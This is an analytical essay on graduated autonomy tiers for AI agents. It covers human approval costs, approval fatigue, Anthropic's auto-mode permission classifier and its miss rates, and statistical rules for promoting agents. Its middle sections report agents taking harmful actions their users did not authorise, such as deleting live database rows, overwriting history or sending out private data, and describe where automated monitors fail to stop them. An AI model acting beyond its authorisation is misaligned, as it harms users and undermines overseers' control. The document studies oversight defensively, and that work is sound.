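# Competitive pressure to skip autonomy tiers when deploying AI agents

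## What autonomy tiers are and what it means to skip one

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as editing files, answering customers or issuing payments. An autonomy tier is a level of authority that defines which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's consent. Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts at a low tier and moves up only on evidence that it is reliable. Stated rules govern each move up (a promotion) or down (a demotion). The vendor, which builds and sells the agent, and the deployer, the firm that uses it, both have a say in the tier at which it runs.

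An agent that handles refunds for a retailer could work at several tiers. At a low tier, it looks up the order and drafts a reply, and an employee issues the money. At a higher tier, it prepares the refund and an employee clicks to accept it. At a third, it pays small refunds alone and passes large ones to a person. At the top tier, it pays refunds of any size, and people review them only afterwards, if at all. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* comes close to recommending the third tier. It advises developers to involve a human in cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments until confidence in the agent's reliability grows.

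*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes the log of one such agent, which could refund up to $500 without human approval. A customer on an $899-a-month plan wanted money back for a feature that had stopped working. The agent verified the account, confirmed that the company was at fault, opened a ticket for a human billing administrator and told the customer to expect the refund within one business day. The tier therefore delayed the refund by up to one business day, with little benefit in this case because the refund was plainly due. If the agent had misread the account, or the customer had been a fraudster, the human review would have saved the company $899.

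### Five levels, and the claim that autonomy is a choice

Later writers most often start from the framework in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) of the University of Washington. The paper defines autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to work without involving its user, and it names each level after the role the user still has. The user is the person or AI agent that makes the request. The table applies these levels to the refund agent.

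| Level | User's role | What the refund agent does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Finds an order or summarises the refund policy when an employee asks | Runs the whole case |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the case with the employee, each doing part of it | Can edit the plan or take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Runs the case and asks for guidance, for instance on whether a worn item counts as faulty | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over directly |
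| 4 | Approver | Runs the case and stops only when it is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential step | Accepts or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Settles every case alone | Can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because at both the agent does most of the work and a person answers questions, but the kind of question differs. In Feng and colleagues' running example, a user asks an agent for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3 the agent may ask what the report should contain, whereas at level 4 it has already decided on a short document in bullet points and asks the user for a yes or no. A person who only answers yes or no can slip into answering yes every time, and Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of level 4.

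The running example also supports their main argument, that an agent's level of autonomy is its developer's decision. The model, its tools, the computer it works on and the user's request all stay the same from level 1 to level 5. At level 1 the user does the searching and occasionally asks the agent for a summary; at level 5 the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis. Since the agent's abilities did not change, the difference in level must come from the developer. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each step, and a weak agent can safely run alone on simple, well-bounded work. So having a good enough model does not by itself settle how much authority an agent should have.

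This seems right about design, but the paper's proposed method for measuring autonomy doesn't fit it well. An evaluator would first run an agent on a set of tasks without help and class it as level 5 if it succeeds. Otherwise, the evaluator would add human involvement step by step until it does. A capable agent could be classed as level 5 even if its developer had built it to ask permission at every turn, because the test measures how much help an agent needs, which again depends on its capability.

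### What an agent can do and what an organisation will answer for

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, uses one scale for what an agent is technically able to do (C1 to C5) and another for what it may do in a given deployment (A1 to A5). The agent's capability limits the highest level it can be permitted. Within that limit, reviewers choose the permitted level by asking whether the risk is acceptable, given how reversible the agent's actions are and who would answer for a failure. An agent should never operate above the level of accountability that the organisation is prepared to accept. If the risk is too high even at A1, the organisation needs to redesign the application before deploying it.

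On the permission scale, an agent at A2 gives advice and people carry it out. At A3 the agent acts under a person's supervision, and each action needs either approval or some way to reverse or mitigate it. At A4 people set the goal and the limits in advance but do not approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. At A5 they set only the policy.

Full autonomy, which an agent reaches at A4, is the authority to carry out a whole task, including irreversible steps, without human approval. Level 5 in Feng and colleagues' scale is stricter because the user has no way to intervene except the off-switch. An agent that needs no approval but that a user can still interrupt and correct is fully autonomous but not at level 5.

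ExxonMobil has deployed two systems one level below what they could do. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could plan and run the repairs unsupervised (C4), but a person approves the consequential ones (A3) because a bad repair can corrupt every system that draws on the same data. The second helps engineers with about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could act (C3) but only advises (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. This is thin evidence about firms in general, since it covers only two systems and comes only from the company's own engineers. But it does show that a company will sometimes deliberately allow a system to do less than it can. One reason may be that much of the damage from a mistake would fall on ExxonMobil's own data and wells.

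Permission can also become outdated, because a tier rests on evidence about a particular agent in particular conditions, and either can change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes the authority that current evidence justifies from what an agent can do and what it has formal permission to do. His example is a trading agent tested and authorised in calm markets. In a severe disruption, the agent has the same model and credentials as the day before, but the tests no longer describe the conditions it works in. Its authority should then shrink, perhaps to smaller positions or to recommendations only, and grow back if new evidence supports it. Shajari tried the mechanism only with a simulated broker, but the conceptual point does not depend on that trial.

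### What a tier attaches to

Some proposals assign a tier to the whole agent. Feng and colleagues, for example, propose certificates that would cap an agent's level. Other proposals assign tiers by skill or type of task. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent holds a separate tier for each skill, so it might answer billing questions alone but still need supervision when it changes a subscription. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, grants levels by class of task, from suggesting code that a person then applies to merging and deploying it unattended.

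Tiers can also depend on the type of action. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool an agent can use as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it only reads data or also changes it, whether the change is reversible, what account permissions it requires and how much money is involved. An order lookup would be low risk and a large refund high risk. The software can then pause for a check, or bring in a person, before a high-risk tool runs. The $500 limit in the refund log applies the same idea more finely by dividing a single action by amount.

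Finer tiers fit the risk better, but they can no longer all be ranked from lowest to highest. Shajari counts one grant of authority as no greater than another only if it is no more permissive in any dimension. Suppose one refund agent may pay up to $1,000 but may not cancel orders, while another may pay only $500 but can cancel them. Neither has the lower tier, because each is more permissive in one dimension. This matters when checking whether a firm keeps to its scheme. A firm can describe its agent as "human-approved" for years while raising the payment limit every quarter, and the label will stay true of the payments still above the limit.

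### Skipping

Skipping a tier means giving an agent a higher tier's authority without the evidence or safeguards the scheme requires for it. Vendors, deployers and users can all do this.

A vendor can skip a tier by shipping a product with a high tier as the default, which then applies to everyone who never opens the settings. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products by Leon Staufer and colleagues, applied the five levels to products on the market at the end of that year and found that agents which operate a web browser ran at levels 4 and 5. Of the 13 products with the most autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent's behaviour. Because the survey used public information and the vendors of the other nine may have tested without publishing, an outsider could not tell whether they had skipped anything.

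A deployer skips a tier when it hands over authority that its own agents have not earned. The same survey found that business agents are typically at levels 1 and 2 while a customer is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once they are running, so a deployer can move an agent up several levels in one step. A firm can also skip a tier without changing any settings. It may keep a human approver who must clear so many refund requests an hour that he reads none of them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats such an agent as operating above its stated level, and proposes checking how long approvers take, how often they reject or edit proposals, and whether they notice wrong proposals that a tester has planted. A firm may also replace the agent's model but keep the agent's authority, even though the evidence for that authority came from the old model. Under *Soei*, an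 agent is automatically demoted if an upgrade worsens its measured performance past a threshold.

Users can skip a tier by turning off approval prompts. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long required approval for each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this included every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system). The agent also has a bypass mode that turns off almost all approval prompts. By Anthropic's own count in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Some users get much the same effect by writing standing rules so broad that they allow nearly any command.

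The quarter of sessions run in bypass mode may include some in which nobody skipped a tier. Anthropic advises using the mode only in isolated environments, where a destructive command can't damage anything valuable. A programmer who follows that advice has replaced one safeguard with another, and Feng and colleagues accept even level 5 agents in a closed environment for the same reason. The count includes both these programmers and those who let the agent run without permission prompts on a machine full of company code.

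Replacing a safeguard is therefore different from dropping it. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes a scheme for software development agents in which a skill may run without human review once automatic scripts can verify every requirement that governs it. Where the scripts cover only some requirements, human reviewers check the rest. This does not skip a tier, because every check that a person used to make still takes place.

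Anthropic's change to its own default is harder to classify. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans began in auto mode, in which a separate model allows or blocks each action in place of the human. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation extends that default in later versions to interactive sessions on every plan. The company published tests in which the model stopped more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. If those results hold in ordinary use, Anthropic replaced a weak safeguard with a better one; otherwise, it moved many users up a tier without sufficient evidence. The documentation warns users against relying on auto mode in place of review for sensitive operations, and organisations that apply Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode. Whether a substitution counts as skipping a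 tier depends on what the new safeguard catches, which is usually measured by the same party that makes the change.

Even a real skip is not always bad. Some tiers protect nobody, or take far more time and money than the harm they prevent would justify, and a firm that drops one of these is being efficient even if its scheme required the tier. Skipping is harmful when the tier was worth the time and money and the loss falls on people other than the firm that saved the time. If the retailer raises the refund agent's limit from $500 to $1,000 without waiting for the evidence, it pays for any mistaken refunds itself, so it has every reason to weigh the risk correctly. But if it lets the agent cancel orders and close accounts unsupervised, customers bear most of the harm from mistakes, and the retailer may benefit even when customers lose more than it gains.

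Any scheme of graduated autonomy raises the question of whether the slower tiers prevent enough harm to justify the lost speed and usefulness. It is also unclear whether a firm will keep to those tiers once a less careful rival has given its own agents full autonomy from the first day.

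## What human approval costs and what it catches

Per-action approval is the tier in which a person must accept each consequential action before it runs. Its main drawback is delay, because the agent stops at each request until the approver notices it, reads it and answers.

### Where the time goes

In a hypothetical example, an agent has a task that needs 30 minutes of machine time, and 40 of its actions require approval. The approver needs 20 seconds to judge each action, but he has other work, so each request waits three minutes before he looks at it. Each approval therefore adds 200 seconds, and all 40 add about 133 minutes. If only the four irreversible actions require approval, the delay is about 13 minutes.

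In general, the task takes M + n(w + j), where M is the machine time, n the number of approvals, w the wait for attention and j the time needed to judge. Judging takes only 13 of the 133 minutes in the example. The approver could eliminate the other 120 minutes, which are spent waiting, by watching the agent throughout, but then he could do nothing else.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Time to finish | Approver's time |
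|---|---|---|
| 40 approvals, approver busy elsewhere | 163 minutes | 13 minutes, in 40 interruptions |
| 40 approvals, approver watching throughout | 43 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 4 approvals, approver busy elsewhere | 43 minutes | 80 seconds, in 4 interruptions |
| No approvals | 30 minutes | None |

How much time and attention the approval tier takes depends mostly on which actions need approval. An agent that asks about four of its 40 actions finishes the task as quickly as one with a person watching all 40, and takes a small fraction of that person's attention.

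The wait can be much longer than three minutes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started a research agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left him three finished code changes. If the agent had needed approval for an action at 10:05, it would probably have done nothing until he woke up. Vorwerck also reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, where a model replaces the human approver, than it did under the previous default. The figure is the vendor's own and measures uninterrupted running time, which is only loosely related to useful work.

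Cutting prompts saves less time when the approver is already at the screen. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. One group had to approve all 18. For another group, a model let eight actions through and asked the participant about the other ten. That group had 44% fewer prompts, but the average time people spent on them was only about 16% lower, at 120 seconds instead of 142. The model had probably removed the prompts that were quickest to answer.

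### More code, and a queue for review

Anthropic found that among business customers who adopted auto mode, which has fewer approval prompts, users ship about 25% more pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review before they join the shared code). Nobody assigned these users to auto mode at random. A developer with a lot to ship, or with tasks that suit long unattended runs, has more reason to switch it on and might have shipped more anyway. Anthropic reports no correction for this, so the true effect could be well below 25%.

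*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has better data on a broader question, covering 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

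Some of that rise would have happened without the tools, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that the tools multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, estimate average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate the gain because it grows with use. Developers chose when to adopt, and the company had generous tool budgets and many new projects, so 1.46 is closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

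The study measures the effect of using AI coding tools at all, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing approvals. It is more useful as evidence of how code review changed. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, and the company kept up by letting more pull requests skip human review. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half.

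Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. This is some evidence that part of the lost review had done little to protect quality. But both measures are coarse. They miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain, according to He and colleagues.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied the same problem among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone increased commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%. But the number of projects a developer worked on rose by only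 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. The number of new apps in four large marketplaces also rose, but total use did not.

Their explanation is that people still do the later stages, such as reviewing and releasing, and extra code can't replace that effort. They model each stage as a combination of what the previous stage produced, X, and human effort, H. In the standard form of such a model, output is

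Y = [aX^ρ + (1 − a)H^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where a is the weight on X and 1/(1 − ρ) is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose for illustration that the two inputs start equal and have equal weight. If AI then made the supply of code unlimited while human effort stayed the same, the output of that stage would rise by only about 26%.

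More autonomy in writing code seems to have added little to releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute a 10% rise in releases to autocomplete and a 20% rise to interactive agents, which together account for roughly all of the 30% total rise. Agents that work alone can therefore have added almost nothing to releases, although they raised the cumulative effect on commits from 140% to 180%. This is a rough inference from rounded figures, and the data are weak on software that companies build for internal use.

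This is partly reassuring for a firm worried about a less careful rival. If the rival removes approval prompts but keeps its reviewers, most of its extra code waits in the review queue. It gets the full speed only if it also reduces review, so the pressure to skip safeguards shifts from the prompts to the review of finished work.

There are signs of this beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the typical rate for AI-assisted ones was about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. But among contributors the study classes as operators of agent fleets, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In another sample of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?*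 (2026) found that most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI closed without explicit review.

### How many dangerous commands people stop

The most direct evidence on what per-action approval catches also comes from Anthropic. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Once each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

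The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode stopped 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so using them as a second check behind auto mode would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. An approver facing 40 prompts per task would reach 50 prompts during the second task. Fatigue explains at most part of the testers' misses, because they approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

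Anthropic supports the experiment with figures from ordinary use. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence about their attention, since most prompts are for harmless commands and a perfectly careful person would approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which suggests that they read plans and respond to them. A plan is easier to understand than a shell command, and the user usually has an opinion about it. The 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, because many of the rejections must be about taste or design.

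### How far to trust these results

Anthropic sells the product, designed the comparison and benefits if customers leave its agent running for longer, which is a reason to want the result replicated. But the gap is large enough that small design choices are unlikely to have produced all of it.

The larger problem is that the testers worked on code that was not theirs, in an environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Someone who would have to restore a deleted customer database has much more reason to read the prompt and also knows which databases matter. The 13.6% figure is therefore a fair estimate for people who click through prompts on work they care little about. It is probably too low for an engineer working on her own company's systems, but nobody knows by how much.

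Anthropic's comparison of real sessions avoids that problem but has others. The company used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

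These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the system flags each kind. If it flagged 1 in 100 manual sessions and 3 in 100 auto mode sessions, about 6 manual and 7 auto mode sessions out of 10,000 of each would contain serious harm, and the ranking would reverse. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates. The two groups may also have been doing different work. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches from auto mode to checking each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however well people review them.

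Auto mode also looks weaker on harder cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that the check missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The sample had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

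The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real cases, which often depended on what the user had meant, while the 11% that auto mode missed in the tester study comes from planted commands that were clearly dangerous. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up a pull request, for instance, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. No figure shows how many of the 52 an ordinary user would have stopped, but people do catch some, because some cases were in the sample only after an employee had refused the action.

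The same post describes a trade-off between protection and interruptions. Auto mode first applies a quick filter, then sends flagged actions to a slower second stage. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the real cases and stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced needless stops to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised misses to 17% of the real cases. Anthropic accepted the extra misses, which may well be sensible for a product whose users would otherwise turn off all checks, but a customer running a payments system might prefer the stricter filter alone.

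Later versions of the check may do better. The safety organisation Apollo Research attacked it with artificial cases, and the miss rate on such cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. According to Yan's summary, the results showed that automated permission systems missed some of the cases where an agent went too far.

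### Approval fatigue in independent studies

People who see many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Researchers with no product to sell have also found it, though mostly by asking people about their habits.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the respondents probably read less carefully than they reported. However, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, they save some of their attention for the riskier requests.

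Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A firm therefore can't assume that engineers who review code carefully also read permission prompts.

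Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without a close look, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also reported approving more actions without close review, but did not report using other safeguards more. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but the results are evidence against training or warnings as an easy fix.

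*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Failures of human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall in both groups). Prompts usually show the command but not its effect. A user who approves a routine-looking installation script approves everything inside it, and few people will open the script to check.

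*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even a clear approval prompt may not contain the information needed to judge an action. Sending a spreadsheet to a supplier can be harmless or a serious leak, depending on what the agent copied into it ten steps earlier. An approver who sees only the last step can review it carefully and still make the wrong decision.

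People do much better at blocking unwanted actions when a prompt describes the consequences in plain language. In Yan's simulated day, seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these, compared with 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. The rate rises to about 68% without the most commonly approved of the seven, a harmless phone call to the airport.

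The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly. Yan's session had only 18 prompts, and nothing in it was hidden in technical language. Still, the gap between the results is large enough to suggest that people are bad at approving long series of commands whose effects they can't see, rather than bad at approving things in general.

Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts don't automatically improve attention. When the model passed on only ten of the 18 actions, including all seven that went too far, participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the people who saw every prompt. A third group, which set standing rules in advance, did worst. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Perhaps they assumed their rules had already filtered out the bad requests. Reviewing 18 actions causes little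 fatigue, so the study doesn't show whether fewer prompts would help someone who normally sees hundreds.

### Which approvals are worth keeping

Developers can remove routine approval prompts for coding commands with little loss if an automated check replaces them. The prompts are frequent, each may delay work by minutes, and people who have already seen 50 prompts stop about one in 20 dangerous commands. Even the automated check may be unnecessary for reading files, or for editing files inside a project that keeps every earlier version. Anthropic lets auto mode skip the check for those actions, since a bad edit is easy to reverse.

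Bypass mode, which removes the prompts without replacing them, is a poor choice outside an isolated environment, even for a developer who approves everything without reading. That developer gives up almost no protection by losing the prompts, but the automated check would have caught most clearly dangerous commands with almost no delay.

Approval is much more valuable when it is limited to a few irreversible actions. In the invented task, one of the four irreversible actions might be dangerous. If the approver is asked to approve all 40 actions in every task, he soon reaches the point at which testers caught about 5%, so approval takes 133 minutes and has a 1-in-20 chance of stopping the mistake. If he sees only the four, he may stay closer to the 17% that testers caught early in a session, and approval takes 13 minutes. The exact rates would differ outside the experiment, but requiring fewer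 approvals could well be both faster and safer.

An approver who knows the system and will have to repair any damage should do better than 17%. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for someone who checks every action. Some of its customers still review certain actions themselves. Besides the Gusto engineer, Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro who checks his agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health does not let auto mode approve emails or chat messages to other people, which can't be taken back once read. Developers also seem willing to accept such prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code.

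Plan approval also adds little delay, because it requires only one wait per task. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people use it to change what the agent does. A firm that dropped plan approval to save three minutes could easily lose more time when the agent spends half an hour on the wrong job. But plan approval can't replace approval of the irreversible steps, because an agent may depart from a sound plan.

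Review of finished work is the hardest case. It is now the main bottleneck, so a firm under pressure can save the most time by cutting it. A study by He and colleagues found no sudden damage when automated reviewers took over much of this work, but the harm it could not measure, such as code that nobody understands, might take years to appear. Some of that harm would also fall on customers rather than the firm. A firm can therefore cut back human review for a long time, ship more than its rivals and see nothing wrong in its own figures.

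The evidence is thinner outside software. The refund agent's requests are more like Yan's prompts than shell commands, since an employee can see the customer, the reason and the amount. If the retailer requires approval only for refunds above $500, the employee sees few requests and has some chance of noticing a wrong one. Replacing that employee with an automated check could lose much more protection than replacing a programmer who clicks through commands, and Anthropic's 89% does not measure how well such a check would recognise a fraudulent refund.

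## How long an agent takes to earn a higher tier

An employee who checks the refund agent's proposals also builds a record of the agent's performance. If she finds no mistakes in 300 proposals in a row, the retailer has some reason to let the agent pay refunds alone. The strength of that reason depends on how much 300 past refunds can show about future ones, so promotion is a kind of statistical test.

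### Rules for moving up and down

*The Digital Apprentice* gives its promotion rule as a formula. It divides an agent's outputs for one skill into successive windows of equal size and computes a correction rate for each, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The agent moves up a tier for that skill only if:

- the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier;
- the rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling;
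- enough outputs reach a quality threshold, where the firm has a validated automatic scorer; and
- a person has recorded an authorisation.

Good figures alone are never enough to promote an agent. The software lowers an agent's tier without a human decision when the correction rate passes a separate limit or when requests look too unfamiliar. The agent must then meet every condition again.

The requirement to improve disqualifies an agent that never needs correcting, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. A firm that adopts the rule should probably waive the requirement for agents already well under the ceiling.

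*Soei* bases its gates on whether independent checks support an agent's claims to have finished its work. A coding agent can hand back edits without step-by-step approval only if every such claim is supported by a check or flagged as unverified. It can run several sessions that build on each other only if checks support at least 95% of its claims. In the paper's data from one developer's 45 sessions, only 136 of 322 completed to-do items (42%) had a check between the edit and the claim.

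Each kind of evidence has a weakness. *The Digital Apprentice* acknowledges that a low correction rate may mean reviewers have stopped looking for mistakes. *Soei* depends less on attentive reviewers, but its prototype records only that a check ran, not whether the code passed.

Other schemes set a minimum amount of experience. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services, scores an agent over its last 50 actions and promotes it only if the score stays above a threshold throughout. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five more before the second and eight more before the third. If each cycle is a two-week sprint, as in Bara's example, reaching the top tier takes at least 32 weeks. Bara describes these minimums as reasoned estimates that still need testing. *Autonomous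 Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers agents that repair computer networks, also requires sustained performance over a minimum period, and reviews an agent for demotion if people keep overriding it.

These schemes promote agents slowly and demote them quickly, for a good statistical reason. Suppose the retailer believes that its agent gets either 0.1% or 5% of refunds wrong. A mistake is 50 times as likely if the rate is 5%, but a correct refund is only about 1.05 times as likely if the rate is 0.1%. It therefore takes 78 correct refunds to offset the evidence from one mistake.

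### How many clean tasks a promotion needs

Let p be the probability that an agent fails on a task. If tasks are independent, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, a firm needs a run so long that an agent that bad would complete it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 tasks with no failures, and showing one below 0.1% takes 2,995. The table is based on an assumed human review rate of 50 tasks a day.

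| Failures found | Tasks to show a rate below 1% | Days | Tasks to show a rate below 0.1% | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 6 | 2,995 | 60 |
| 1 | 473 | 10 | about 4,740 | 95 |
| 2 | 628 | 13 | about 6,290 | 126 |

A single failure raises the number of tasks required by more than half. The firm also must decide in advance how many failures it will allow. If it plans for 299 clean tasks but extends the test to 473 after a failure, an agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Further extensions raise that chance.

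Sometimes a failure restarts the count. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, note that safety-critical work commonly requires developers to remove every known fault, including any that appear during the test. Changing an agent's prompt or model to fix a fault creates a new version, which a strict firm would test from zero. If repairs left the agent's true failure rate unchanged at 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, it would need about 6,900 tasks on average, or 139 days, to complete 2,995 in a row without a failure.

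Short windows prove much less. Fifty clean actions, the length of AWS's window, rule out only failure rates above about 6%. An agent with a 2% failure rate would still complete 50 actions without failing 36% of the time. AWS's score covers more than failures, and AWS offers its numbers as a starting template, but 50 good actions don't prove that an agent can handle high-stakes ones.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends stricter reliability requirements at higher levels of autonomy, because at lower levels a person reviews the output and catches some of the failures. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below p takes about 3/p tasks in a row without a failure. A requirement ten times as strict therefore takes about ten times as long to demonstrate, so the highest tiers are the slowest to earn.

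The stricter test is not always worth it. Suppose the average refund is $60 and a five-minute review costs $2.50. Once the agent has passed the 1% test, its mistakes probably cost less than 60 cents per refund on average. The 0.1% test would take about 2,700 more reviews, at a cost of about $6,700. Even at a failure rate of 1%, those reviews would prevent only about $1,600 of mistaken refunds, so it is efficient to skip them.

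The answer changes if the agent closes accounts and a wrongful closure costs a customer $2,000. A failure rate of 1% then costs an average of $20 a task, and the stricter test saves much more than it costs. However, customers would receive most of those savings, while the retailer would pay for the reviews.

### What a clean record can hide

The calculation assumes that the test tasks are independent and have the same mix as the later ones, that the results are judged correctly, and that the version does not change. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) takes these assumptions from older work on software reliability.

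Reviewers' errors of judgement can have the largest effect on how long the test needs to be. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If refund reviewers noticed mistakes at that rate, 299 apparently clean refunds would show only that the failure rate was below about 7%. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 2,200 refunds, or 44 days instead of six. A firm can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known ones, which *The Digital Apprentice* also recommends, and then lengthen the test accordingly.

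Similar tasks also provide less evidence than the same number of varied tasks. If a faulty batch of headphones leads to 50 nearly identical requests, the agent will probably get them all right or all wrong, so the retailer learns little more from them than from one request.

A change in the task mix can make an agent's record misleading even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent fails on 0.2% of simple returns and 5% of disputed subscription charges. When disputes are 2% of its work, its overall failure rate is about 0.3%. If the retailer launches a subscription service and disputes rise to 20%, the failure rate rises to about 1.2%, so an agent that passed the 1% test would now fail it.

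If only the proportions have changed, the firm can recalculate the failure rate from its records for each type of task. It can't do this for a new type of task because, as Zhao notes, reweighting can't replace missing observations. A rare type poses nearly the same problem because the record contains so few examples. If 2% of 299 refunds involve disputes, the record contains about six disputes, and no failures in six disputes rules out only failure rates above about 39% for that type.

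This is a reason to give each skill its own tier, but separate tiers take longer to earn. If ten skills each need 299 clean tasks, the agent must complete 2,990 in total, as many as the stricter test requires for a single skill.

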